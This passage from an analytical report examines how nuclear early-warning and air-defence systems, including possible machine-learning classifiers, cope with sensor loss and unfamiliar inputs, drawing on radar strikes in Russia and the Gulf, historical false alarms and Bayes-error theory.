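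Drones reached Armavir on 22 or 23 May 2024. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, reports that satellite images confirm damage to at least one of the two radars. Ground photographs shared on social media appear to show severe damage to both buildings. A few days later Ukraine attacked a Voronezh-M radar at Orsk, some 1,500 kilometres from the territory it controlled. Images of Orsk show signs of fire around the site but no visible damage to the radar. The physicist James Acton judged that the Orsk attack had apparently failed, and in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024) he calls Armavir "severely" damaged.

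All three radars were operational again by 2026, according to *Early warning*, a page on the independent reference site Russian strategic nuclear forces. It is still unclear how long the outage at Armavir lasted.

Acton thought the loss probably did little harm to the Russian system as a whole, because the system has some redundancy. The Orsk radar covers the Middle East and western China, so it could take over part of Armavir's sector, and satellites could still detect launches. But Russia may have had only four of its newer warning satellites working in January 2026. According to *Russian strategic nuclear forces*, four are enough to watch all likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably need ten.

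Russia lost dual phenomenology, the check of one kind of sensor against another, wherever no other radar covered the same area as Armavir. The Soviet Union had a similar weakness because it never completed its radar network, so it could not apply the two-sensor rule strictly and relied more on satellites (Podvig, 1994). In the invented example used earlier, losing the radar would cut the share of alarms that were genuine from about half to one in a thousand, even if the satellites worked as before.

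Ukraine's motive is disputed, and it could have affected how Moscow interpreted the loss. A Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that the two stations monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. Acton's calculations, as Liang reports them, suggest that Armavir could help detect ballistic missiles in a narrow sector that includes Crimea, but drones and aircraft only in unlikely circumstances. He found no plausible role for Orsk, which is too far away and faces Kazakhstan. The conventional war could therefore explain an attack on Armavir, but hardly one on Orsk. Acton worried that Russia might suspect Washington of ordering the strikes to prepare for a nuclear war, although he was sure that Washington had not.

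### The Gulf in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against American bases across the region. In *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings*, Reo, Magdy and Toropin (2026) reconstructed the campaign from satellite images and interviews with four regional officials. They found that Iran concentrated at first on aircraft hangars and the systems that detect incoming strikes, then widened its targets to warehouses and housing. ABC News had counted at least ten strikes on radar sites by mid-March (*US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck*, 2026).

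The most important target was the AN/FPS-132 in Qatar, a fixed radar with three faces that together cover every direction. It is in the same family as the radars in Greenland and at Fylingdales that would track a missile coming over the Arctic. The Aviationist (2026) gives its maximum range as 5,000 kilometres and notes that Qatar owns it, although many reports call it American. Qatar bought it for its own defence, in a sale that the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Qatar* (2013) priced at $1.1 billion.

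Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced on the first day that they had "completely destroyed" the radar, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran claims it destroyed US missile tracking radar in Qatar* (2026). Satellite images from early March support a smaller claim, showing damage to the north-eastern face, debris on the roof and water from firefighting. Qatar's defence ministry confirmed that Iran had targeted the radar but did not describe the outcome, and UNITED24 Media cited analysts who thought the other two faces might still work. In April, photographs from the ground showed burnt components and wiring. At the end of October, Reo and colleagues described the damage as significant but still could not say whether the radar was beyond repair.

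Iran also targeted the AN/TPY-2, a smaller radar that crews can move by trailer. It guides the interceptors of the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) system and can also work alone as a forward sensor. The evidence is strongest for the one at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. Images showed damage there, a Jordanian source confirmed the damage to ABC News, and Reo and colleagues report that the radar was "said to be destroyed". A photograph of the supposed wreck spread online, but The War Zone could not verify it (*Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*).

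Elsewhere, the damage to buildings is clearer than the damage to radars. Iranian weapons hit two THAAD sites in the United Arab Emirates. In Saudi Arabia they hit a building that had housed an AN/TPY-2 in January, but ABC News could not tell whether the radar was still inside. TRT World's *US suffers nearly $4B in military losses* carried an Anadolu news agency count of four AN/TPY-2 radars hit. The extent of the damage was unclear, but the article still gave a value of $2 billion for the lost and damaged components.

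Reports conflict about what some of the targets were. Early reports said that a drone had struck a missile-defence radar under a dome at the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain. Later images suggested that the target was satellite communications terminals, which sit under similar domes, though Reo and colleagues still describe the Bahrain domes as radar enclosures. In November 2026 Iran again claimed to have destroyed an American radar in Bahrain. US Central Command denied it and said it had intercepted two drones, according to CNA's *Iran targeted US radar system in Bahrain* (2026). These conflicting accounts would make the events hard to label if they were used as training examples of sensor loss.

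The public record of the damage is also incomplete because each side controlled many of the pictures of its own successes or losses. At the US government's request, two of the largest commercial suppliers of satellite images restricted or withheld pictures of the region, while Iranian state media published their own. *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), a Washington Post analysis carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, checked 128 of the Iranian images. It verified 109, excluded 19 as inconclusive and found no manipulation. It also found ten damaged structures that Iran had not shown. The absence of a picture of a wrecked radar is therefore weak evidence that the radar survived.

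### What filled the gaps

Other ground radars, missile-defence ships and infrared satellites continued to cover the region. William Alberque, a former NATO arms-control official, told ABC News that losing one AN/TPY-2 leaves a force only "partially blinded", because the remaining radars can share their data. According to Army Recognition, a network with fewer long-range tracks depends more on radars that track the missile from other angles, and defenders may have to wait longer for confirmation before they fire.

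Nobody outside the armed forces has measured how much the losses reduced warning. The War Zone looked into reports that damaged radars had delayed alerts in Israel and could not trace them to an original source. Figures from the United Arab Emirates are suggestive at best. About 5 per cent of Iranian missiles and drones got through the country's defences until 9 March, and 25 per cent did on 10 March, after which the government stopped publishing complete figures. But the higher figure covers a single day, and the Emirati radar sites were damaged in the opening days of the war, so radar loss alone does not explain a sudden change more than a week later.

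The United States could replace some equipment, but only by leaving less for other places. In March, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to The War Zone, that the military was rushing to replace the radar in Jordan. The army had only 13 radars of that type worldwide. Two regional officials told Reo and colleagues that the United States had since moved many aircraft, air-defence systems and communications systems out of the Gulf. A distant computer that receives no data from a radar cannot distinguish between one that has been destroyed and one that is being moved.

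Other inputs disappeared along with the radars. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) describes strikes on radars, satellite communications and refuelling aircraft, and on 27 March an E-3 Sentry, an aircraft that carries a large radar. In it, Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, says the choice of targets was "not random". Iran also severely damaged the air operations centre in Qatar that had run American air campaigns in the region (Gordon, 2026, *US Air Operations Center in Qatar Was Severely Damaged by Iran*). A model that assumes sensors fail one at a time, for unrelated reasons, would have described that war poorly.

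Both sides kept striking radars after the April ceasefire. AFP's *US strikes radar installations in Iran* (2026) reports that the US attacked two coastal surveillance radars in June. Less than a week later, Iran damaged the radar at Kuwait's international airport, according to Space War's *Kuwait says morning Iran strikes hit airport radar, caused injuries*. Airport and coastal radars are not part of nuclear warning, but these attacks add to the evidence that radar loss is ordinary in modern conventional war.

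### Attacks on satellites

Warning satellites have no comparable combat record, since no country is publicly known to have attacked another's in wartime. The evidence comes instead from the jamming of other satellites, weapons tests and a nuclear explosion in 1962.

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* reports that Iranian jamming cut connections to Starlink, the satellite internet service, by up to 80 per cent in the region between 28 February and 30 April 2026. Over the same period, interference with satellite navigation affected 1,100 vessels near the Strait of Hormuz. Some lost the signal, and others received false positions. Russia has built a mobile jammer, Tirada-2, for use against communications satellites.

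An infrared sensor can detect a plume without radio, but the satellite needs radio to send the detection to the ground. Military links are better protected than a ship's navigation receiver or a household internet dish, so the 80 per cent figure can't be applied to missile warning. The false positions may be a better guide to the type of error to expect. If a transportable radar had the wrong position or time, it could record a missile's movement perfectly and still place the launch point in the wrong country.

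Dazzling, the optical equivalent of jamming, floods a sensor with light from a laser or another bright source, so a missile plume no longer stands out from the background. A strong enough source can also damage the detector permanently. Natural and accidental sources can have a similar effect. In late 1975, intense infrared light from the western Soviet Union repeatedly flooded the sensors of American warning satellites. Some observers feared a laser, but the Pentagon concluded that the light came from burning gas pipelines.

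China in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021 each used a missile to destroy one of its own satellites in low orbit, below about 900 kilometres. The main American warning satellites orbit far higher, so these tests provide little evidence about the danger to them. The new low-orbit tracking satellites are much closer to the altitudes of the tests. Their number protects them, because destroying one leaves only a moving gap in coverage, which lasts at any given place until the next satellite passes over.

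A nuclear weapon in orbit could threaten many satellites at once. In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, and American officials later said it would carry a nuclear device. They linked the programme to Cosmos-2553, a satellite Russia had launched in 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 kilometres up, but did not claim that Russia had already placed a warhead in orbit. Russia denies that it intends to put nuclear weapons in space. In April 2024 it vetoed a United Nations resolution that would have reaffirmed the existing ban.

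The best-known evidence of what such a weapon would do comes from Starfish Prime, an American test on 9 July 1962. A 1.4-megaton warhead exploded about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, forming an artificial radiation belt, parts of which lasted for years. Satellites that passed through it lost power as their solar cells deteriorated, and their electronics began to fail. The belt eventually disabled roughly a third of the satellites then in low orbit. They included Telstar, a communications satellite that the United States launched the day after the explosion.

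That history is better evidence of how satellites are damaged than of how much damage is likely today. Only about two dozen satellites were in orbit then, with early electronics, and today's military satellites are shielded against radiation. But it shows that damage can build up for weeks after the flash, and that adding more satellites of the same design gives limited protection, because they all have to cross the same radiation belt.

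High-altitude explosions also immediately affect sensors that survive. They ionize the air, which then absorbs and bends radar beams, usually more at the low frequencies of long-range warning radars than at the higher frequency of an AN/TPY-2. The heated air also glows in the infrared and can hide a plume or a warhead behind it. In a large attack, the first detonations could degrade the data on every missile that followed. Peacetime sensor logs contain no examples of these effects, so developers would have to simulate them using data from the tests of the 1950s and 1960s.

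### What each loss does to the data

When a radar is destroyed or jammed, or a satellite is attacked, a model receives only a missing value, a noisy measurement or a false signal, often with no indication of the cause.

| Loss or interference | What reaches the software | Likely mistake after peacetime training |
|---|---|---|
| Radar destroyed or switched off | A missing input | Treating the lack of a track as the lack of a missile |
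| One face of a radar damaged | No data from one direction, while the radar still reports | Treating the blind sector as searched and empty |
| Radar jammed | Raised noise and a shorter range | Reporting false tracks, or missing faint real ones |
| Infrared sensor dazzled | A saturated patch of the image | Mistaking the light for a plume or an ordinary fault |
| Navigation signals falsified | False positions or times | Placing a real missile in the wrong location |
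| Shared link or control centre lost | Several missing inputs at once | Counting one cause as several independent failures |
| Nuclear explosion in space | Noise at first, then gradual failures on many satellites | Treating the failures as normal ageing |

Damage to one face can be harder to handle than the loss of the whole radar. If the Qatar radar kept two faces working, a simple status signal could correctly show the station as operating. Unless the software had a separate status for each direction, it would treat the lack of detections on the blind side as evidence that nothing was coming.

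Noise can cause a surprisingly large error. In a textbook model of a simple radar receiver, the chance that noise alone crosses the detection threshold in any one measurement is

P(false detection) = e^(−T/N)

where *T* is the threshold and *N* the average noise power. Suppose engineers set *T* at 13.8 times the normal noise, which gives one false detection in a million measurements. If the noise doubles and the threshold stays put, the exponent halves and the rate rises to one in a thousand. A radar makes a great many measurements each second, so the screen fills with false detections.

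Most modern radars avoid false alarms from jamming by raising the detection threshold along with the noise, but this shortens their range. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the noise reduces the detection range by about 16 per cent, and a sixteenfold rise halves it. The remaining tracks may look normal, but they begin later and contain fewer points. For a model trained on long, clean tracks, this is a covariate shift, even if the missile is a familiar type.

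Redundant sensors give less protection when they depend on a shared link, because losing that link cuts them all off at once. In an invented example, five sensors are each out of action one night in a hundred. If they fail independently, all five will be down together one night in ten billion. If all their data also passes through a control centre that fails one night in ten thousand, total loss becomes about a million times more likely. Russia seems to have had such a failure in May 2001. According to Military Review's *Domestic means of early missile warning. Part 2*, a fire at a control centre near Moscow cut communication with the country's warning satellites for 12 hours.

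### When silence is evidence

A sensor can go silent for harmless reasons, such as the fire, maintenance, power cuts or old age. Russia was down to three warning satellites in November 2013 and lost its only geostationary one the following June, according to headlines on the Russian strategic nuclear forces website, with no attack involved. The more common such harmless causes are, the less a sensor's silence reveals about an attack, so informative missingness is a matter of degree.

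Bayes' rule gives the calculation. Let *A* be a nuclear attack and *D* the event that a particular radar goes dark on a given night:

P(A|D) / P(not A|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|not A)] × [P(A) / P(not A)]

The last term is the odds of an attack before the radar stopped sending data. The term in the first square brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is how much the loss of data should change those odds.

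The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a warning radar stops working with probability 0.5 in a nuclear attack and 0.001 on a peaceful night. Losing the radar is then 500 times as likely in a nuclear attack as on a peaceful night, so the loss is strong evidence of one. If a conventional war begins and the enemy attacks radars, the probability of losing this one without a nuclear attack might rise to 0.2. The likelihood ratio then falls from 500 to 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and the loss is only weak evidence of a nuclear attack.

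If the chance of a nuclear attack that night was one in a thousand, the peacetime ratio raises it to about 33 per cent and the wartime ratio to about 0.25 per cent. A model that had learned the peacetime relation would overstate the danger more than a hundredfold, at a time when leaders were already frightened. This is concept shift, and the radar data alone can't reveal it.

A second silent radar makes the error worse. A model that treated the two losses as independent would multiply 500 by 500 and get odds of 250,000 to 1. In a campaign like Iran's, however, one strike on a radar makes another likely. Suppose that after the first radar goes silent, the probability that the second does too is 0.9 in a nuclear attack and 0.6 in the conventional campaign. The second silence then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so the two together favour nuclear attack by 3.75 to 1.

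Training on wartime records could produce the opposite error. None of the radar losses at Armavir or in the Gulf was part of a nuclear attack. A classifier trained only on those cases would learn that losing a radar never indicates a nuclear attack, and could discount the first losses in a real one. Data from more conventional wars would improve the estimate of P(D|not A) but not of P(D|A), which has to come from simulation or from someone's judgement of how an attacker would behave.

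A setting that indicates a conventional war is under way would help the model use the right ratio, but a single setting would be too crude because the ratio also depends on the radar. Using invented figures again, a Russian analyst in May 2024 might have put the chance of losing Armavir in the conventional war at 0.2 and the chance of losing distant Orsk at 0.01. With the chance of losing either radar in a nuclear attack still at 0.5, silence from Armavir would favour nuclear attack by 2.5 to 1 and silence from Orsk by 50 to 1. These figures illustrate Acton's worry about how Moscow would read the attacks. The software would therefore need information about which radars an enemy has a conventional reason to hit.

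A report from the radar site could resolve much of this uncertainty. If the crew reports a burned-out transformer, the radar's silence is no longer much evidence of an attack. If the crew reports a drone strike on the antenna, analysts can compare it with the rest of the conventional campaign. But the report must reach the warning centre within minutes, and in the Gulf, Iran struck the communications terminals as well as the radars.

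## Cases in which warning and air-defence systems met unfamiliar conditions

The errors described so far, such as software that treats a blind sector as empty sky, are predictions from physics and probability. Working systems have also met conditions their designers had not allowed for. Four cases, from 1960 to 2003, are documented well enough to show roughly which assumption failed. As far as the public record shows, all four systems followed rules that engineers had written. A fifth case, over Ukraine in 2025, is the closest recent example of an opponent changing a weapon during a war.

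### Thule, 1960

The first radar of the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System began work at Thule in Greenland, now called Pituffik, at the end of September 1960. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, the system relied on a missile following an arc "from which it would not deviate", so that a few position measurements would be enough to forecast its impact point to within 300 miles. The radar swept two flat beams across the northern sky, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizontal, and a missile would climb through both. The Air Force had asked for a system that rejected false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but apparently nobody had considered that the moon could also cause them.

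On 5 October the moon rose into the radar's beams. The radar could detect missiles out to about 2,500 nautical miles, and an echo from that distance returns in about three hundredths of a second. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, during which the radar sends out more pulses. A receiver that times the echo from the most recent pulse will place the object far too close, which is probably why the moon looked like an object within missile range.

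The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) received a level-five alarm, the highest at the time. But the object took 20 minutes to move from the lower beam to the upper one, far longer than a missile would, and the computer produced no impact points. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, agrees with Ray that NORAD treated the alarm as false.

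Other accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" across the continent. In Radomes' *BMEWS*, a technician who served at Thule recalls thousands of threat warnings and the doors of Cheyenne Mountain closing for hours. Ray places NORAD's display at a different site, Ent Air Force Base, so the memoir is unreliable on at least that detail. The two official studies probably describe the reaction more accurately. If the 99.9 per cent figure is right, though, the system was highly confident in a wrong answer, which is the fault Rautenbach fears in machine learning.

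Engineers soon fixed the problem, according to the memoir, by shifting the receiver to a new frequency every second and a half whenever the moon was due to rise, so that its late echoes no longer registered. This left the receivers slightly out of tune. Test equipment and vehicles driving near the antennas caused the next false alarms. Later ones came from satellites and their debris, which set off both beams at Thule and in Alaska until a modification in July 1961. Each fix removed only one cause of false alarms. Because of budget cuts, Thule had also opened without the tracking radar that was meant to reduce them.

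### The Soviet satellites, 1983

The designers of Oko, the first Soviet warning satellites, had planned for interference from sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that the satellites watched the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Sunlight reflected from clouds would have to cross a long stretch of atmosphere to reach the sensor. They believe the sensors also had filters for wavelengths that the atmosphere absorbs. This design delayed detection until a missile had climbed at least 10 kilometres, or at least 30 at the longer of the two likely wavelengths. Podvig adds that the designers made the satellites' coverage overlap partly so that the sun would not blind all of them at once.

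Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the sun, a Soviet warning satellite (Cosmos 1382, according to the AI Incident Database) and US missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the reflection of sunlight from high clouds. The warning system reported five missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and Soviet ground radars detected nothing.

Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, suggests that this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service the year before. If so, a model trained on every recording from that first year would have had no example of it in its training data. The designers understood this kind of glare and had worked to avoid it, but they underestimated how bright it could get or how the software would respond. Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not properly handle sun reflections.

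The correction is less clear than at Thule. From 1984 the Soviet Union also placed warning satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. Forden thinks the purpose was simply to provide a second angle on the missile fields. But Podvig reports that the Soviet Union had registered the orbital positions in 1981, so the alarm cannot have prompted the plan, though it may have hastened it. A second angle is a weaker check than radar, but it does help, because glare that reaches one satellite will rarely reach the other at the same moment.

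### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radars measured its height and speed well enough but could not resolve its shape. Forden and colleagues consider it almost certain that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm for the sequence of signals that an American Trident submarine missile would produce. Such a rule would be reliable only if nothing else produced the same sequence.

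Research rockets often flew from Andøya, but this one had four stages and was the largest yet launched there. The first two stages fell away too low for the radars to detect. The third burned out below the horizon, then coasted up into view behind the fourth. It trailed the fourth at about the same speed and distance as a Trident's discarded first stage trails the rest of the missile. The fourth stage climbed much as a Trident does on its second stage, and the rocket shed its nose cone at a similar height and speed to a Trident.

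The Norwegian research rocket that Russian radars detected in January 1995 was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the main American silo fields would take to Moscow. A high-altitude nuclear explosion there could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Russia has never released official details, but the radars most probably set off automatic alarms. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russian satellites were monitoring the American silos and would have shown no launches. The alert reportedly ended after about ten minutes.

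The Black Brant launch would be harder for a machine-learning system to classify correctly than the moon's echo. The echo behaved like no missile, so a check for unfamiliar inputs might have caught it. The same check would probably have missed the Black Brant, which closely resembled a known missile, the Trident. The launch was a small concept shift, because a radar picture that had indicated a Trident could now also indicate a research rocket.

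A launch notice issued beforehand contained the information needed to tell the two apart, which the radar data lacked. The United States later proposed a jointly staffed centre for sharing warning data with Russia. According to Forden, American defence officials admitted that in 1995 the centre would have done nothing except help pass on that notice.

The satellite check had also weakened by the time Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that Russia's ageing satellites could work for no more than 17 hours a day. Outside those hours, a similar launch would have produced the same radar alarm with no satellite data to check it against. A country that lost its satellites in a war would be in the same position.

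### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The American Patriot system combines a radar, software that classifies what the radar detects, and interceptor missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop short-range ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board thought this approach suited defence against a heavy missile attack.

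Patriot did not face a heavy missile attack in the 2003 Iraq war. It engaged nine Iraqi missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The system classified one friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and another as a ballistic missile, and Patriot batteries shot both down, killing three crew members. The U.S. Army identified the aircraft as a Navy F/A-18 and a Royal Air Force Tornado. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy one.

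Patriot performed well against the targets it was built for. The board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Its error rate on aircraft also looks small, at two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. Because Patriot engaged only nine missiles, however, those two friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of the targets it fired on in these engagements. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles, the same error rate would have made the friendly share about 0.2 per cent. This is an example of label shift, in which a change in the ratio of missiles to friendly aircraft can make a system's alarms much less trustworthy even if the radar and the aircraft are unchanged.

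Factors other than the imbalance also contributed. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query, and the board found that this identification system "performed very poorly", as it already had in many exercises. Links to other radars were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing, according to which officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and their skill at following aircraft had atrophied. This gap in the crews' experience was much like the gap in the software.

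In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the physicist Postol proposed another cause, that two Patriot radars tracking the same aircraft in the same mode could generate a false missile track. If he is right, the large number of batteries, about 60, was also an unfamiliar condition. But Postol calls his explanation an informed guess, and the board said there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

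The board recommended repairing the identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The army later reported changes to hardware, software and tactics. After trials in 2004 and 2005, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion requires simulators with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". A developer of a machine-learning classifier would need the same realistic mix of targets, because Patriot would have scored very well on a test set made up mostly of missiles.

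### Written rules and learned ones

These cases suggest that brittleness is not unique to machine learning. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, contrasts rule-based software, which is consistent and reproducible, with neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain. But she illustrates the danger of false alarms from AI with the Soviet satellites and the Patriot shootdowns, which both involved rule-based software. Its failures were also consistent and reproducible, so the same glare would have triggered the same Soviet alarm again.

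Her distinction matters more for repair. The engineers at Thule could identify the assumption that had failed and write a specific exception for the moon. A neural network has no single line of code that contains such an assumption, so its developers would have to add examples, retrain it and check that it still handled everything else. But retraining might cover many kinds of stray echo at once, whereas the engineers dealt with the moon, the vehicles and the satellites one after another.

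With either kind of software, the correction came after the failure. The designers at Thule and the Oko designers had each listed some sources of false alarms in advance, but the source that caused the failure was either missing from the list or worse than expected. Patriot's faulty identification system is a partial exception, since exercises had exposed the problem and nobody had fixed it. False alarms in peacetime left time for repairs, but there would be no time to repair a system that first encountered an unfamiliar weapon during a nuclear attack.

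The cases cannot show how often warning systems fail on unfamiliar inputs. They are famous because something went wrong, and nobody publishes a list of the unfamiliar inputs that systems handled correctly, such as the Iraqi Scuds that American satellites detected in the Gulf War. All four cases are also false alarms. The record could hardly include a missed nuclear attack, since there was none to miss.

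Not every false alarm is an example of distribution shift. Two of the best-known American ones had nothing to do with unusual objects in the sky. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) describes how software simulating a Soviet attack for a computer test got into NORAD's live display in November 1979. In June 1980, a failed 46-cent chip put false missile counts into routine messages. The simulated attack would have been a familiar input to a model trained on simulations, and better generalisation would not have exposed it as false. Officers called off both alerts because the satellites and radars themselves showed no attack.

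### Iskander missiles over Ukraine, 2025

Unlike the moon or clouds, an opponent at war can choose the change that most degrades a defence system. Russia may have done so with the Iskander-M, a short-range ballistic missile, and the Kinzhal, a related missile launched from aircraft. Patriot's software calculates where an interceptor should meet its target, which is easiest when the target follows a smooth path. The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the modified missiles dived steeply or turned sharply near their targets. Ukraine's reported interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37 per cent in August 2025 to 6 per cent in September.

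The War Zone's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* reported in August that the Defense Intelligence Agency had confirmed part of this account. The agency said that Russian improvements let the missiles manoeuvre and that Ukraine had struggled to use Patriot consistently. In its examples, Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June but shot down or suppressed seven of 13 on 9 July. A Ukrainian air force spokesman had described both the manoeuvres and new radar decoys in May, three months before the interception rate reached its August high. The manoeuvres alone therefore do not explain why the rate collapsed in September. Russia would have had to improve them again, use them more often or change something else.

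Data from a longer period make the fall look less sudden. *Iskander*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, gives the numbers of Iskander-M missiles launched and intercepted. The figures for the first two periods also include the similar North Korean KN-23.

| Period in 2025 | Launched | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to the start of summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
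| 1–24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

On these figures, the summer was the exception, and October's interception rate was close to the rate from earlier in the year. RUSI does find a longer decline since about 2024 in places that Patriot was known to protect. But the monthly rates vary widely because Ukraine tended to intercept either most of the missiles in an attack or none. Six engagements produced 52 of the summer's 67 interceptions. In one of them, Ukraine shot down 17 of 27 missiles, enough to change that month's rate substantially.

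RUSI weighs three explanations for the decline and does not settle on one. One is that Russia may be firing the missile on a steeper path. The missile would then arrive faster and could turn more sharply, because the aerodynamic force available for turning rises with the square of speed. A steeper path also reduces the missile's range, which fits a recent emphasis on targets within 150 to 200 kilometres of Russian-controlled territory. The main objection is that Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, has hit test targets faster than an Iskander, though the older PAC-2 may have more trouble with targets that turn sharply.

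The second possible explanation is better decoys. They would fit the reports of a software upgrade more closely than a steeper path would, because most missiles can already fly several trajectories. However, RUSI found no concrete evidence of better decoys. RUSI doubts the third explanation, that Russia overwhelms the defences by firing many missiles at once, because Ukraine seems to do better against larger groups.

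A shortage of interceptors, which is not among RUSI's three explanations, could also lower the interception rate. A battery that is running short will fire less often, so the rate will fall even if the Russian missiles haven't changed. The War Zone described the supply of new Patriot systems and interceptors as strained. Limited coverage can also lower the rate. RUSI credits Ukraine with only six Patriot batteries, so some of the missiles that got through may have been aimed at places with no Patriot. Neither a shortage of interceptors nor limited coverage would be a failure of the software.

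Even if manoeuvres caused the whole decline, a warning system would not necessarily miss the missiles. A system can recognise that a missile is on its way without predicting its position as precisely as interception requires. RUSI notes that ballistic missiles remain fairly easy to distinguish from drones and cruise missiles because of their speed and height, even when Ukraine can't shoot them down. The episode is more relevant to predicting where a missile will land, which late manoeuvres also make harder.

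Both sides can keep adapting. In May the Ukrainian spokesman thought that Ukraine's partners were already working on improvements to Patriot, and RUSI expects Russia to respond to any such improvements with further changes of its own. Repeated attacks give Ukraine new tracks to study and let Russia see which changes work.

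## What theory says a model can infer after a shift

Ukraine's partners could study the altered Iskander using months of recorded tracks. In a nuclear attack with a new weapon, warning software would have minutes to interpret data unlike its training data. Statistical theory implies a limit on how well any model can do this, and the limit depends on the source of the error.

After a shift, a model can face three problems, each affecting a different part of the Bayes' rule calculation used earlier for a silent radar. The sensor data may be too poor to tell an attack from something harmless, in which case the true likelihood ratio is close to 1 and even a perfect model learns little from the data. The model may start from a wrong expectation of how likely an attack is, which puts an error in the prior odds. Or it may have learned a relation between data and events that fails for the new weapon,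 which makes its estimate of the likelihood ratio wrong. Making the model more capable does not help with poor data, helps somewhat with wrong expectations, and may help a great deal with the wrong relation.

### The error no model can avoid

Suppose that an attack and a harmless event are equally likely, and that a model knows exactly how often each one produces each possible sensor picture. The best it can do is to choose, for every picture, the event that produces it more often. It will still be wrong whenever the other event was the cause. Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, proves that the resulting error rate is

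minimum error = ½(1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the sensor data from the two events differ. Each possible picture has a probability under each event, and TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities. It is 0 if both events produce every picture with the same probability and 1 if no picture could come from both. For example, an infrared alarm that goes off in 80 per cent of attacks and 20 per cent of harmless events has a TV of 0.6.

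In an invented example, a satellite and a radar together give a TV of 0.95, so even the best possible model is wrong 2.5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this minimum error rate the Bayes error. If losing the radar cuts TV to 0.6, the Bayes error rises to 20 per cent, and no model can do better, whether it is the written rules at Thule or a future AI. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) gives a more general version of this result that also covers events that are not equally likely.

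Processing the same data more cleverly can't raise TV. A generative model could fill in the missing radar track with a realistic one, but it would build that track from the satellite data and past flights. The track would add no new information about this flight, and it could do real harm if a crew mistook it for a second confirmation.

More measurements help if their errors are independent. Nielsen reviews an older bound under which the error rate after *n* such measurements is at most ½ρⁿ, where ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the two events' data overlap. If ρ is 0.8, the error rate is below 5.4 per cent after ten measurements and below 0.6 per cent after twenty. Detecting a glider late therefore reduces accuracy as well as warning time, because the radar takes fewer measurements. But sunlight on a cloud distorts each measurement in the same way, so more measurements from the same satellite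 may help very little.

If a conventional and a nuclear glider look identical to every sensor, TV is 0 and the error floor stays at 50 per cent, however long the system tracks the glider.

A capable model might also use intelligence about the unit that fired the missile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an intelligence report names a nuclear-armed unit in 90 per cent of nuclear launches and 20 per cent of conventional ones. The total variation distance then rises from 0 to 0.7, and the error floor drops from 50 per cent to 15 per cent.

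This reply is correct, but the improvement comes from the extra data. A simple program given the same report would have the same floor. A general-purpose model's advantage is that it could read a report that nobody had put into a fixed format beforehand, such as the launch notice for the 1995 Norwegian rocket. The report would still have to be true and arrive in time.

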